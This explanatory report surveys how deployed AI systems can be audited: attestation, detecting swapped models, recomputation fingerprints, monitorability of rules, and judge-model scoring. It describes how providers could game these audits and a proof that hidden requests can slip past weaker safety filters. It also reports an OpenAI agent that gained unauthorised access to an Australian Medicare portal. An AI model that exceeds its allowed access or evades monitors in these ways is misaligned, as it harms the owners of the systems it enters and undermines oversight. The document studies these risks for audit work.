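- Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found losses of 15% and 17.5% with two models at a fixed request rate. They report these as gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower speed. The first token took 22% to 28% longer to arrive.
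- Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured 1% to 3% on the newer B200 with tuned software, but 30% to 40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, which appears to sell such systems, so an independent test of the lower figure would be useful.

Asad and Grunseid trace much of the slowdown to a fixed delay of about 12 microseconds each time the main processor sends the GPU a piece of work. Bundling the work for each token into one package nearly removes this part of the slowdown. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that the slowdown on Nvidia's H200 also shrinks with longer inputs and larger batches of requests. A small service with short chats and little traffic may therefore lose more speed than a busy one.

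An outsider who accepts an attestation has to trust that the manufacturer designed the chip correctly and kept its signing keys safe. Somebody must also have read the published program, because the measurement only identifies it. If the model runs on a GPU, the outsider needs evidence from both the main processor and the GPU. Even then, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an attacker who takes over the protected virtual machine that controls the GPU also undermines the GPU's protection.

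Physical access is a further weakness. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker extracts secrets by inserting a device between the memory modules and their slots. If the secrets include the signing key, the attacker can forge attestations. *TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres are harder to attack this way. That reassures an auditor who distrusts only the shop, if the shop rents a machine in a large cloud company's building, but is much less reassuring if the auditor also distrusts the company that owns the building.

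### Testing a model by its replies

Without attestation, an outsider can try to identify a model from its replies. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how providers can secretly serve a different model from the one they advertise. One motive is to save money, for instance by serving a quantised version, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits. This saves memory but changes the replies slightly.

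Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare replies from a service with replies from a trusted copy of the model. They ask both the same questions many times and calculate

D = (average similarity within the trusted replies) + (average similarity within the service's replies) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups).

The similarity of two replies is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. If both groups come from the same model, D should be close to zero. To decide whether D is too large, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the groups many times, recalculating D after each shuffle. If the original D exceeds 95% of the shuffled values, the auditor concludes that the models differ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

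With 25 questions and an average of ten replies to each, the test detected a median of 77.4% of changes such as quantisation. It detected every swap for a different model except within the Llama family, where it detected about three quarters. It was much worse at distinguishing 32-bit from 16-bit weights. Small numerical differences between machines should matter little because the test compares overall patterns rather than exact replies.

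Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 per audit. They accepted either precision as genuine and flagged 11 services. A flag isn't proof of fraud, because a software bug or an undisclosed setting can also change the replies. The services of Together AI, one of the nine companies, passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company.

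More recent studies focus on companies that resell access to other companies' models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three resellers and found, for example, that one reseller's "GPT-5" differed from the official service. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a different test, which flagged 78% of swaps to another base model and only 8% of cases in which the same model ran at a slightly different temperature, a setting that controls randomness. But it also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model used a different level of reasoning effort, so an auditor has to match that setting. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) uses 16 models and also estimates the share of requests that a reseller diverts to another model.

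A provider that recognises the test questions can pass by answering them with the genuine model while using a cheaper one for everybody else. The test also covers only the time of the audit, so it can't show which model wrote a particular reply at another time.

### Recomputing a recorded reply

An auditor with the model's weights can check a reply by running the model again on the logged prompt. Even if the provider was honest, the new reply usually won't match the logged one exactly, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the result. With rounding to three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The order depends on the type of GPU, the software and how many other requests the machine is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same question 1,000 times with random sampling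 switched off and produced 80 different replies.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses a compact fingerprint of the model's activations to avoid exact comparison. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest activations in the last layer, which rounding affects least, and encodes them as a 258-byte polynomial. The auditor recomputes the activations and counts how many of the 128 differ substantially.

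In the researchers' tests, at most 28 differed when the provider was honest, even with different GPUs or software. At least 67 differed when somebody had secretly added instructions to the prompt, and at least 125 when the provider had used another model. A threshold of 38 therefore classified every case correctly. The researchers expect small model updates and minor prompt changes to be much harder to detect. They also found only a narrow margin between the usual 16-bit precision and the cheaper 8-bit precision.

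A fingerprint shows that the model processed the text but not that the model wrote it. A provider could let a cheap model write the reply and then run the expensive model over it once to get valid fingerprints. This would still save money, because a model can process a finished text several times faster than it can write one.

The main method in *DiFR* checks the writing itself. The provider and the auditor use the same seed, a number from which software generates a fixed series of random values. For each possible token i, the software calculates

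z(i) = ℓ(i) + T · g(i),

where ℓ(i) is the model's score for the token, T is the temperature and g(i) is a random value from the seed. The model writes the token with the highest z. If the auditor's calculation gives "Mill" 9.40 and "your" 9.37, and the provider's reply contains "your", rounding could explain the difference of 0.03. If the reply contains a token with a score of 5.10, rounding is a poor explanation. The auditor averages these differences over many tokens.

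More than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. After 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly separated honest replies from those of a model quantised to 4 bits. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The shop's reply about the courier has only 19 tokens, so the auditor would have to combine it with many others. Karvonen and colleagues also developed an activation fingerprint that detects 4-bit quantisation from just two tokens, but it doesn't check how the provider chose the words.

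Differences between machines make both methods less sensitive. With one model, the seed-based method couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest examples came from two types of GPU, at least with simple averaging. Detecting a compressed working memory in the same model took fingerprints of 7.25 bytes per token when the provider and auditor had different types of GPU, and 0.28 when they had the same type. The difference between two honest software packages was about as large as the difference this compression made. An auditor therefore has to decide in advance which differences are acceptable.

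Auditors can reduce their work by checking a random sample of requests. If a provider uses the wrong model for 1% of requests, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The provider must hand over its fingerprints before it learns which requests the auditor will check.

The seed-based method, like recomputing a probe's scores, requires the model's weights. If the model is closed, only the provider and anyone it admits, such as evaluators whom the European Commission appoints, can use either method. The seed-based method also requires the provider to let customers set the seed and the shop to log it. An auditor can avoid seeds by requesting replies at temperature zero, but a dishonest provider could serve the right model only for those requests.

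### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In zkLLM, a system from 2024, the model's owner publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's parameters without disclosing them. According to *Generating Privacy-Preserving Personalized Advice with Zero-Knowledge Proofs and LLMs* (2025), the owner can then prove that the committed parameters produced a given output. The auditor can check this proof without seeing the parameters or trusting the hardware.

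The obstacle is speed. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) reports that zkLLM needs roughly 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens. Ong et al. and Karvonen et al. both estimate that proving or checking a 2,000-token reply would take more than two weeks, but they assume a separate proof for every token. If one proof can cover a finished text, 15 minutes is more realistic, though still impractical for a shop that sends thousands of replies a day.

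Numerical differences also complicate these proofs, which require a model expressed in exact arithmetic. *NanoZK* (2026) notes that some of a language model's operations are hard to express this way. A proof about the exact version doesn't automatically apply to a reply that a GPU computed with rounding. *IMMACULATE* (2026) therefore proves a weaker statement, that the provider's calculation stayed within a set distance of the committed model's.

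Another way to save time is to prove only part of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies this method to models with up to 70 billion parameters. Errors outside the sampled part can go unnoticed, so the method deters regular cheating by a provider but offers weaker evidence about a single reply.

### Which methods are in use

Public Merkle logs are used every day for website certificates, and cloud companies rent out GPUs with a confidential mode. Researchers have used statistical tests to audit commercial services since at least 2024. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC to check work done on strangers' computers, with rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work. Karvonen and colleagues have released software that works with vLLM, a common program for running open models, and have tried it on outside providers. Zero-knowledge proofs for large models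 are still at the research stage.

The table compares what the techniques can support. A shop that wanted evidence for all four claims would have to combine several of them.

| Technique | Records unchanged | None missing | Stated model produced the reply | Stated monitor ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain that only the operator holds | Only against people who can't rewrite the whole chain | Detects gaps, with the same limit | No | No |
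| Hash chain or Merkle tree with outside witnesses | Yes, once the witnesses have the latest hash | Only for records that entered the log | No | No |
| Comparison with other parties' records | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Attestation | Yes, for each signed reply | Only for events that must pass through the attested program | Yes, if the model runs in the TEE and the attestation covers its weights | Yes, but its verdict may be wrong |
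| Statistical test of replies | No | No | Only for the service in general, during the test | No |
| Recomputation with a seed or fingerprints | Partly, since edited text may no longer match | No | Strong evidence if the auditor has the weights; fingerprints alone don't show who wrote the text | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, for each proved reply | No | Yes, for the part of the calculation that the proof covers | No |

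## Which requirements cannot be settled by watching a running model?

Even a complete, unaltered log doesn't settle every requirement. Some rules stay undecided however long the monitor runs. Others depend on many sessions at once, on facts the log doesn't record, or on words such as "reasonable" that a person has to interpret.

### Every invoice is eventually paid

Suppose the shop has a second agent that pays its suppliers, and this agent must eventually pay every invoice:

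□(invoice → ◇paid)

Suppose a rule requires an agent to pay every invoice eventually, with no deadline. If an invoice that arrives on 1 March is still unpaid on 1 April, the monitor can't report a violation, because the agent could still pay it on 2 April. The same is true ten years later. If the agent does pay, the monitor can't report that the rule is satisfied either, because the next invoice might stay unpaid forever.

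In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) show that a rule of this form never gets a final verdict. Their version has requests and acknowledgements instead of invoices and payments. After any finite trace, the system could acknowledge everything from then on, which satisfies the rule, or receive requests forever without acknowledging them, which breaks it. They conclude that no run-time monitor will be useful for such a rule.

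A company might still find such a monitor useful, because it could list the unpaid invoices by age and leave a manager to decide which are too late. Bauer and colleagues also think it can make sense to monitor such rules using a finer scale of four verdicts. But the monitor can't show an auditor that the agent broke the rule.

The problem disappears if the trace ends. If the shop closes for good on 31 December, any invoice still unpaid then is a breach. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) allows for this by defining rules over both finite and infinite traces. An auditor could set an artificial end, such as the close of the financial year, but an unpaid invoice that arrived the day before would then count as a breach.

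A deadline works better:

□(invoice → ◇[0, 30 days] paid)

The table compares the verdicts with and without it. Each payment must include its invoice number, or the monitor could credit the payment to the wrong invoice.

| Date | What happens | No deadline | 30-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Invoice A arrives | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 20 March | The agent pays A | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
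| 2 April | Invoice B arrives | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 3 May | B is still unpaid after 31 days | Inconclusive | Violated |
| 10 May | The agent pays B | Inconclusive | Violated |

No event occurs on 3 May, so the monitor needs a clock to notice the breach. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) therefore treats what a monitor can still decide as depending on both the events so far and the current time.

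The deadline also changes the rule, since the payment on 10 May satisfies the original requirement but breaks the new one. The monitor checks a real duty if a contract or law sets the 30 days, but if an engineer chose the number to make the rule checkable, a violation shows only that the agent missed the engineer's target.

### Which rules can get a verdict?

Computer scientists call a rule monitorable if watching a running system can lead to a final verdict on whether the rule holds. Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, credits Pnueli and Zaks with the first formal definition, which calls a rule monitorable after a given finite trace if some continuation would settle it. Bauer and colleagues call the rule itself monitorable if this condition holds after every possible finite trace.

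A bad prefix is a finite trace with the verdict "violated", and a good prefix is a finite trace with the verdict "satisfied". Bauer and colleagues added the "ugly" prefix to these existing terms. No continuation of an ugly prefix will produce a final verdict. A rule is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. For the invoice rule without a deadline, every finite trace is ugly.

Some rules become undecidable only after a certain event. Suppose the shop requires that either the first event is a payment in advance or the agent eventually pays every invoice. If the first event is a payment in advance, the rule is satisfied at once. After any other first event, the monitor will never reach a verdict. Amjad and colleagues call rules like this weakly monitorable, because at least one trace settles them.

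"Inconclusive" can therefore mean that the monitor should keep watching or that it can stop. Bauer describes how to tell the difference before anyone deploys the monitor. A program converts the rule into an automaton, then looks for an "inconclusive" state from which no path leads to "satisfied" or "violated". This can take a lot of computation for long formulas, and Bauer shows that no simple check of a formula's form can replace it in general.

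A monitorable rule may still be of little use for compliance. The rule that the agent must greet the customer at some point (◇greeting) is monitorable, because a greeting satisfies it. But no finite trace breaks it, so the monitor can never report a violation while the session is open. Amjad and colleagues call a rule "bad monitorable" if some finite trace can break it (or if nothing can), and "good monitorable" if some finite trace can satisfy it (or if nothing can). A compliance team normally needs bad monitorable rules, which include every safety property, such as the erasure rule.

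A rule that mixes safety and liveness can be split. Amjad and colleagues give a new proof of Alpern and Schneider's theorem that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property, meaning one that no finite trace can violate. For example, the shipping rule ¬ship U paid combines "never ship before payment" with "payment eventually arrives". A monitor can report violations of the first part, and the shop can set a deadline for the second or leave it to its accounts department.

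*Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (2022) proves that no single procedure can compute the exact verdict for every rule that relates numbers from different steps, because it cannot always work out whether a future event could still change the result. The shop can still check that the day's refunds total less than €5,000 by adding them up.

### Rules about many sessions

The rules so far each apply to a single trace, but a rule that the agent must offer refunds equally often to men and women applies across many sessions. If the agent doesn't offer a woman a refund in one session, it could be treating men and women equally or discriminating, and a longer trace of that session wouldn't show which.

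Clarkson and Schneider named such requirements hyperproperties. A property is a set of acceptable traces, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable collections of traces. The logic HyperLTL extends LTL with the phrases "for every trace" and "for some trace", so a formula can compare sessions:

∀π ∀π′ □(same_request(π, π′) → same_offer(π, π′))

Any two sessions π and π′ that contain the same request must also contain the same offer. Two logged sessions are enough to break this rule, so a monitor that stores earlier sessions can report a violation. It can't confirm that the rule holds, because the next session might break it.

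This formula suits conventional software better than a language model. A model's replies are partly random, so the same customer could make the same request twice and get different offers. The monitor would report violations all the time, even if the agent treated men and women alike. The shop needs to compare the probability of an offer in each group, which it can only estimate.

Suppose the agent offered refunds in 208 of 400 conversations with women (52%) and 240 of 400 with men (60%). The difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 15. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the men may have returned more faulty goods. To find out whether gender affects the offers, the shop could send the agent pairs of requests that are identical except for the customer's name, which is testing rather than monitoring. Comparing the refund rates also requires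 knowing each customer's gender, which the shop's logs may not record. Alamdari and colleagues leave fairness to future work.

### What a clean sample can show

A maximum error rate is also a rule about many sessions. If the shop promises that at most one session in 1,000 will break the erasure rule, no single session can show whether the shop is keeping that promise. A random sample of sessions can provide evidence that it is.

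If a share p of all sessions contain a violation, the chance that n randomly chosen sessions are all clean is

(1 − p)^n.

If the true violation rate is 0.1%, the probability of seeing no violations in 3,000 sessions is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean sample less likely, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.1%. For any n clean sessions, the bound is approximately 3 divided by n, so showing that the rate is at most one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean sessions.

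If the reviewers find one violation among the 3,000, the bound rises to about 0.16%, and the sample no longer supports the promise.

The calculation also assumes correct labels. If the labeller finds only 80% of violations and misses the rest at random, the bound rises to 0.125%. If it always misses a certain kind of violation, the sample can't be used to bound how often that kind occurs. The reviewers must draw the sample from all sessions, including any missing from the log, and they can't discard a sample with violations and draw another.

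A random sample of September's sessions can support an estimate of September's violation rate, even if all the violations happened in one week. Applying that estimate to October also requires assuming that conditions stay the same. A new model version, a changed system prompt or a seasonal rush could raise the rate. The assumption is weakest when someone is trying to cause violations, because an attacker who finds a method that works will use it again.

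### Facts outside the trace

Whether a monitor can settle a rule also depends on what it can observe. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes on monitoring under uncertainty, defines a rule as monitorable for a particular observer if, whatever that observer has seen so far, some further observation could give them a definite answer. The same rule can be monitorable for the bank, which sees payments arrive, but not for a supplier's auditor, who sees only the agent's messages.

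Harm to a user often happens after the session and somewhere else. If the shop's agent recommends a glue for mending a toy and a child has an allergic reaction a week later, the trace may contain no broken rule. The shop could learn of the harm and link it to the session only if somebody complains.

Checking whether a statement is true usually requires outside sources too. Alamdari and colleagues mention a 2024 case that held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's false statements. A monitor couldn't have recognised them as false from the conversation alone, because it would have needed the airline's actual policy. Giving the monitor access to a database solves part of the problem, but the monitor can then check only whether the reply agrees with the database. *SoK* cites research that found professional fact-checkers work similarly, comparing a claim with sources they accept rather than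 directly with the world.

Somebody may first have to rewrite the statement so that it can be checked. If the agent tells a customer that a jacket is "our most popular", a checker needs to know over what period and whether popularity means sales or ratings. *SoK* reviewed 121 works and found none that formally specified how to write a claim in checkable form or how to correct a published verdict. The shop would have to make such a correction if it learned that its sales figures were wrong.

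Many legal duties apply to an organisation rather than to its software. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write a monitoring plan, but no event in an agent's trace shows whether the plan exists. If an employee has to approve large payments, the log can show that they clicked "approve" after two seconds, but not whether they had the training to judge the payment.

People can also divide their conduct so that no single trace contains a violation. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a rule that an agent must not process a transaction above $10,000 without human authorisation. An employee could avoid the check by asking one agent to pay someone $9,000 and another agent to pay the same person a further $9,000. If both agents belong to the same company, it can combine their logs, provided it can tell that one employee made both requests. If different providers run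 the agents and each monitors only its own, neither sees both payments. The company's bank does, because both payments leave the same account, so the bank is a better place to apply the rule.

Open-weight models present the same problem on a larger scale. A copy run on someone else's computers sends no events to the original provider, so the provider's monitor has no record of its use. The operator can attach their own monitor, as the shop might, but they can also leave it out or retrain the model to behave differently. A licence may forbid this, but the provider cannot check compliance from its own servers. Companies that supply services to the copy, such as banks and email providers, can still check the actions that reach them.

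### Rules that need judgement

Some legal requirements are deliberately worded to leave room for judgement. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a deployer with reason to think that a system presents a risk must inform the authorities "without undue delay". The shop could write this as a 24-hour limit, which a monitor can check. But 20 hours might be too long if people were in danger, and 30 might be acceptable if the shop spent the time confirming a minor fault. The monitor's verdict is useful evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the shop met the legal requirement.

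"Necessary" works in a similar way. C-Trace's data-minimisation rule relies on the deployer's own list of the data each purpose needs, so whoever writes the list makes the legal judgement. If the list says customer support needs a date of birth, the monitor will pass every call that includes one, even if a court would find the date unnecessary.

Alamdari and colleagues warn that a formal rule can fail to capture the full complexity of a social concept, a problem already known as the "Formalism Trap". They point out that writing a formula means choosing what to monitor, how to translate a requirement and whose interests to put first. A company could choose a narrow definition of discrimination, pass its own check every month and consider the matter settled. Alamdari and colleagues also mention the risks that companies overconfident in monitoring will deploy unsafe systems and that someone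 will use a monitor to enforce a malicious rule.

The main reply is that people can at least inspect and dispute explicit rules. Alamdari and colleagues cite work by Lam and others, who argue that audits need explicit, verifiable criteria rather than vague assessments of whether a system is "fair" or "safe". If the shop publishes its 24-hour limit, a regulator can object that it is too long. If the shop instead asks a language model whether each report was prompt enough, the model applies a standard that nobody can read.

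This reply is convincing only if the people affected can see and challenge the rules. Research that Alamdari and colleagues cite found that audits rarely involve the people a system has harmed. A customer cannot dispute a formula in an internal repository any more easily than a vague promise. The shop can reduce the problem by recording who chose each definition and why, and by using breaches of the explicit limit to select cases for a person to judge.

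### When a filter is weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies a case in which the monitor has the relevant text, but recognising what it means takes too much computation. A filter reads each request to a powerful, untrusted model and decides whether to pass it on. The filter's trainers can send the model requests but have no access to its weights.

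The filter must let nearly all innocent requests through and run much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues consider the second condition realistic because a company with a filter as powerful as the model could train the filter to do the model's job instead. The company would also have to ask whether the filter itself was safe.

They prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent requests, there is a model and a source of harmful requests such that no filter of this kind can tell the harmful requests from the innocent ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Roughly, the harmful request is locked inside ordinary-looking text, and only the model, not the filter, has time to unlock it. Cryptographers widely accept assumptions of this type, but nobody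 has proved them.

Ball and colleagues also prove versions in which the model cooperates with malicious users, for instance through a shared secret. In these versions, much more powerful filters fail, including ones with as much running time as the model.

Readers may object that no normal company would build a model that behaves like this, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. They reply that weaknesses which look artificial in theory have often led to real attacks, and cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case. This is a good reason not to promise that a filter will stop every harmful request, but it isn't evidence that any model in use today hides requests in this way.

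A second result concerns filters that read the model's replies, and it allows the filter to run for longer than the model. But the proof depends on a kind of harm that neither the filter nor the model can look up, and that becomes apparent only in the outside world. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They note that a filter is trivial to build when harmful replies are easy to recognise. The shop can therefore still block any reply that contains an erased address in plain text.

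Their conclusion, that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, is broader than the theorems, which show that some models defeat certain filters. A filter may still stop most of the violations that occur in practice. The first result also depends on the filter having little time, and a log audit is less constrained by time. An auditor with access to the model could rerun a suspicious request overnight and examine what the model does with it, though by then the user would have received the original reply.

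## Who receives the evidence, and what has monitoring found in practice?

A monitor's verdict has no effect until someone reads it, checks it and passes it to a person who can act on it. In the online shop, the verdict concerns a reply the agent sent after the customer had asked for their data to be erased. The reply said that a courier could collect a jacket from 12 Mill Lane.

### One alert, from verdict to report

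The alert should identify the rule, the model and the labeller, each with its version. It should also include the two events in the witness and record whether the customer received the reply. A reviewer can then find the case quickly, and an auditor can rerun the check months later, even if the shop has since changed the rule.

Triage comes first, and software can do most of it. It merges alerts from the same session, so five mentions of one address become one case. It also checks each alert against the customer database, which may show that nobody asked for erasure or that 12 Mill Lane is the shop's own address. This check saves a lot of work because most alerts about rare violations are false. The software then ranks the remaining cases by urgency, placing an email that gave the address to a stranger above a reply that only the customer saw.

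A person then reads the two events and the messages around them, and records a decision with a reason. The reviewer confirms the breach but still has to find out where the address came from. The agent had mentioned it earlier in the conversation, so it may have repeated the address from there after the database had deleted the record. Or the deletion may have failed, and the shop still holds the data. The result of the database tool call should show which happened. If the agent repeated the address, the shop can fix the fault by changing the agent. If the deletion failed, the customer's request is also still unfulfilled.

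Next, someone who knows the law has to decide whether the agent broke a legal duty as well as the shop's own rule. The GDPR normally gives a company up to a month to tell a customer what it has done about an erasure request, so repeating the address a few minutes after the request may not break the law. But if the deletion failed and nobody fixes it, the shop will eventually be in breach. If the agent sent the address to a stranger, the shop may have to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the disclosure is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The same verdict can therefore lead to a software fix, a late deletion or a formal notification.

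The shop should record when the agent sent the reply, when the alert arrived and when each person made a decision, because an authority may ask when the shop became aware of the problem. Any report should also separate what the shop has ruled out from what it hasn't examined. For example, finding no other affected customers is weak evidence if the shop searched only one day's sessions.

### What each recipient needs

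| Recipient | Needs | Can usually do without |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance officer | Open cases with their witnesses, urgency and deadlines | Records of compliant sessions |
| Auditor | The rules and their history, the labeller's measured error rates, a random sample that includes sessions without alerts, evidence that the log is complete | Customers' names |
| Regulator | An account of the incident, the number of people affected, the times of the shop's decisions, the underlying logs on request | A constant feed of events |
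| Affected person | A plain explanation of what happened to their data, what the shop has done and how to object | Formulas and model versions |

A system that suits the compliance officer may not suit the auditor, because the officer wants a short list of likely violations, while the auditor also has to find out what the list left out. The affected person usually sees the least evidence, although they may be the only one who knows whether the address was theirs or whether any harm followed.

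### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent was researching medical spending in an internal evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

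| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
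| 14 September | Staff begin to verify the report | 87 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the breach to 18 June and its discovery to 11 August, so it counts 84 days until OpenAI's email. The time difference between the countries probably explains the gap.

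About two thirds of OpenAI's delay came before it noticed the breach. Live monitoring missed the incident, and OpenAI found it later in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, so the evidence was in its records but nobody had recognised it. The remaining 29 days passed between discovery and notification. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports OpenAI's explanation that it was validating and investigating the facts. The EU AI Act's 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen on 27 August, but that rule covers high-risk systems in the EU and didn't apply here.

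OpenAI also sent the notice to the wrong place, an inbox where the public reports security flaws, and the email stayed there for almost 36 hours. A company can avoid this delay by keeping a list of emergency contacts and asking each recipient to confirm receipt.

The email contained much of what a recipient needs. In it, OpenAI described what the agent had reached, said its review had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. But at first the agency had only OpenAI's account to rely on. The agency's own monitoring should have provided a second record, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

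### Running compliance scores in govllm

Managers who oversee thousands of sessions often want a single figure instead of a list of cases. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) describes govllm, open-source software that scores replies for compliance and uses the accumulated scores to choose which model answers future requests. Dussert argues that an audit on one day can't establish that a system still complies later, because even if the code stays the same, users start making requests nobody anticipated.

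The operator first chooses criteria, such as data privacy and transparency, and gives each a weight. The weights add up to 1. A language model acting as a judge then gives the reply a score s between 0 and 1 on each criterion, and the overall score is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

Each criterion also has a minimum score. If a model falls below any of the minimums for a particular use, govllm stops sending it requests for that use. A new model must pass a set of test prompts and get a person's approval before it goes into production. If its score later drops too far, govllm suspends it. The judge scores a reply only after the user has received it, so a bad score can't stop that reply.

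Without the minimums, a model could make up for poor privacy with excellent transparency. But even a separate score for each criterion can hide violations if they are rare. If 100 of the shop's million sessions break the erasure rule, its score on that rule is 99.99%. But the rule protects only customers who have asked for erasure. If 3,000 customers have asked and each had one session, the agent complied in only 96.7% of the sessions where it could have broken the rule. A compliance officer who sees only the 99.99% has little reason to investigate.

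Mistakes by the judge can also hide a decline. Suppose a share c of replies is compliant, and the judge passes a share a of the compliant replies and a share b of the others. The average score is then

ca + (1 − c)b = b + c(a − b).

If a judge passes 95% of compliant replies and 60% of violating ones, a fall in real compliance from 100% to 90% lowers the score only from 95% to 91.5%. If the judge passes everything, the score never changes. Dussert found that, in one answer format, small models tended to answer "compliant" whatever the reply contained. Sometimes the judge's written reason correctly described a violation while its answer was still "compliant", so operators should keep the reasons as well as the scores.

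Dussert tested four small judge models on 49 example replies, asking four yes-or-no questions about each reply. The judges agreed with the expected answers between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, averaged over three question orders, while random guessing would give about 50%. Changing only the question order cut the best judge's agreement on data privacy from 77.5% to 52.5%. The worst judge, Mistral 7B, gave reasons that matched its scores 93% of the time, so a consistent explanation is poor evidence that a judge is right.

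Assigning each criterion to the judge that did best on it raised agreement to 72.6%. But Dussert chose the judges and measured the improvement on the same cases, so the gain might disappear on new ones. Experts still need to validate the expected answers. Each criterion had about ten cases, so Dussert puts the uncertainty of each agreement rate at roughly ±30 percentage points. Dussert also warns that the results may not apply to larger models.

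A more promising idea in govllm is to treat disagreement between judges as a reason to ask a person. In one test, one judge scored a reply 0 and another scored it 1, a split that an average would have hidden. However, in production govllm assigns each criterion to a single judge, so there is no second score to compare. All the judges read the same reply only in a separate test mode. Dussert leaves for future work whether disagreement reveals real legal uncertainty and whether the software detects declining compliance in production.

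### What NIST learned from practitioners

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected a much wider range of difficulties in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4). They held three workshops for government staff, companies and researchers in April and May 2025, and reviewed 87 papers. They report over 250 participants in total, though their attendance figures for the three workshops add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements into six categories of monitoring, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers.

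| Category | Question | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Does the agent still find the right order after a model update? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | How often do tool calls time out? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Do customers know that they are talking to a machine? |
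| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Can a stranger obtain somebody else's order history? |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and other rules? | Does the agent respect erasure requests? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Does automated refund handling leave some groups worse off? |

Compliance and operational monitoring each made up a smaller share of the material than the other categories. For compliance, participants seemed more concerned with what to monitor than with how to monitor it, partly because rules keep changing and differ between countries.

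Fragmented logs were a common complaint. The parts of an AI system often run on different computers that keep separate records, and delays between them make it impossible to capture the state of every agent at the same instant. This can affect verdicts that depend on the order of events. If the clock in the shop's email service runs ten seconds slow, the combined log may show an email as sent before an erasure request when it was sent after, and the monitor will miss the breach.

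Participants also lacked ground truth, meaning answers known to be correct that they could compare with the system's output. For live conversations, these answers often arrive late, cost a lot or don't exist. The shop can't calculate its labeller's error rate until people have labelled a sample of real sessions, and it may not learn for weeks whether a promised refund arrived.

Providers and deployers each have only part of the information. A provider doesn't know how people use its model unless it monitors that use itself or a deployer reports back. Deployers can't see what outside applications do with their data. When employees use AI tools through personal accounts, the employer may have no record. Participants also asked who should fix a problem once somebody finds it, and some noted that companies have little incentive to report incidents.

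The report is good evidence of what specialists found difficult in 2025, but it doesn't measure how often monitoring fails. Two of the three workshops were by invitation only. The participants' remarks come from notes and are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether a complaint reflects one company's experience or an entire industry's.

### Complete logs, privacy and trade secrets

A complete log of the shop's agent includes customers' private messages. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, companies can't legally share some personal data in activity logs without consent, and promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Even without names, the time and details of an agent's actions can identify the person it acted for. If the log records that somebody in a small village returned a wedding dress on Tuesday afternoon, the neighbours may know who it was. Companies also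 withhold information to protect trade secrets or avoid lawsuits.

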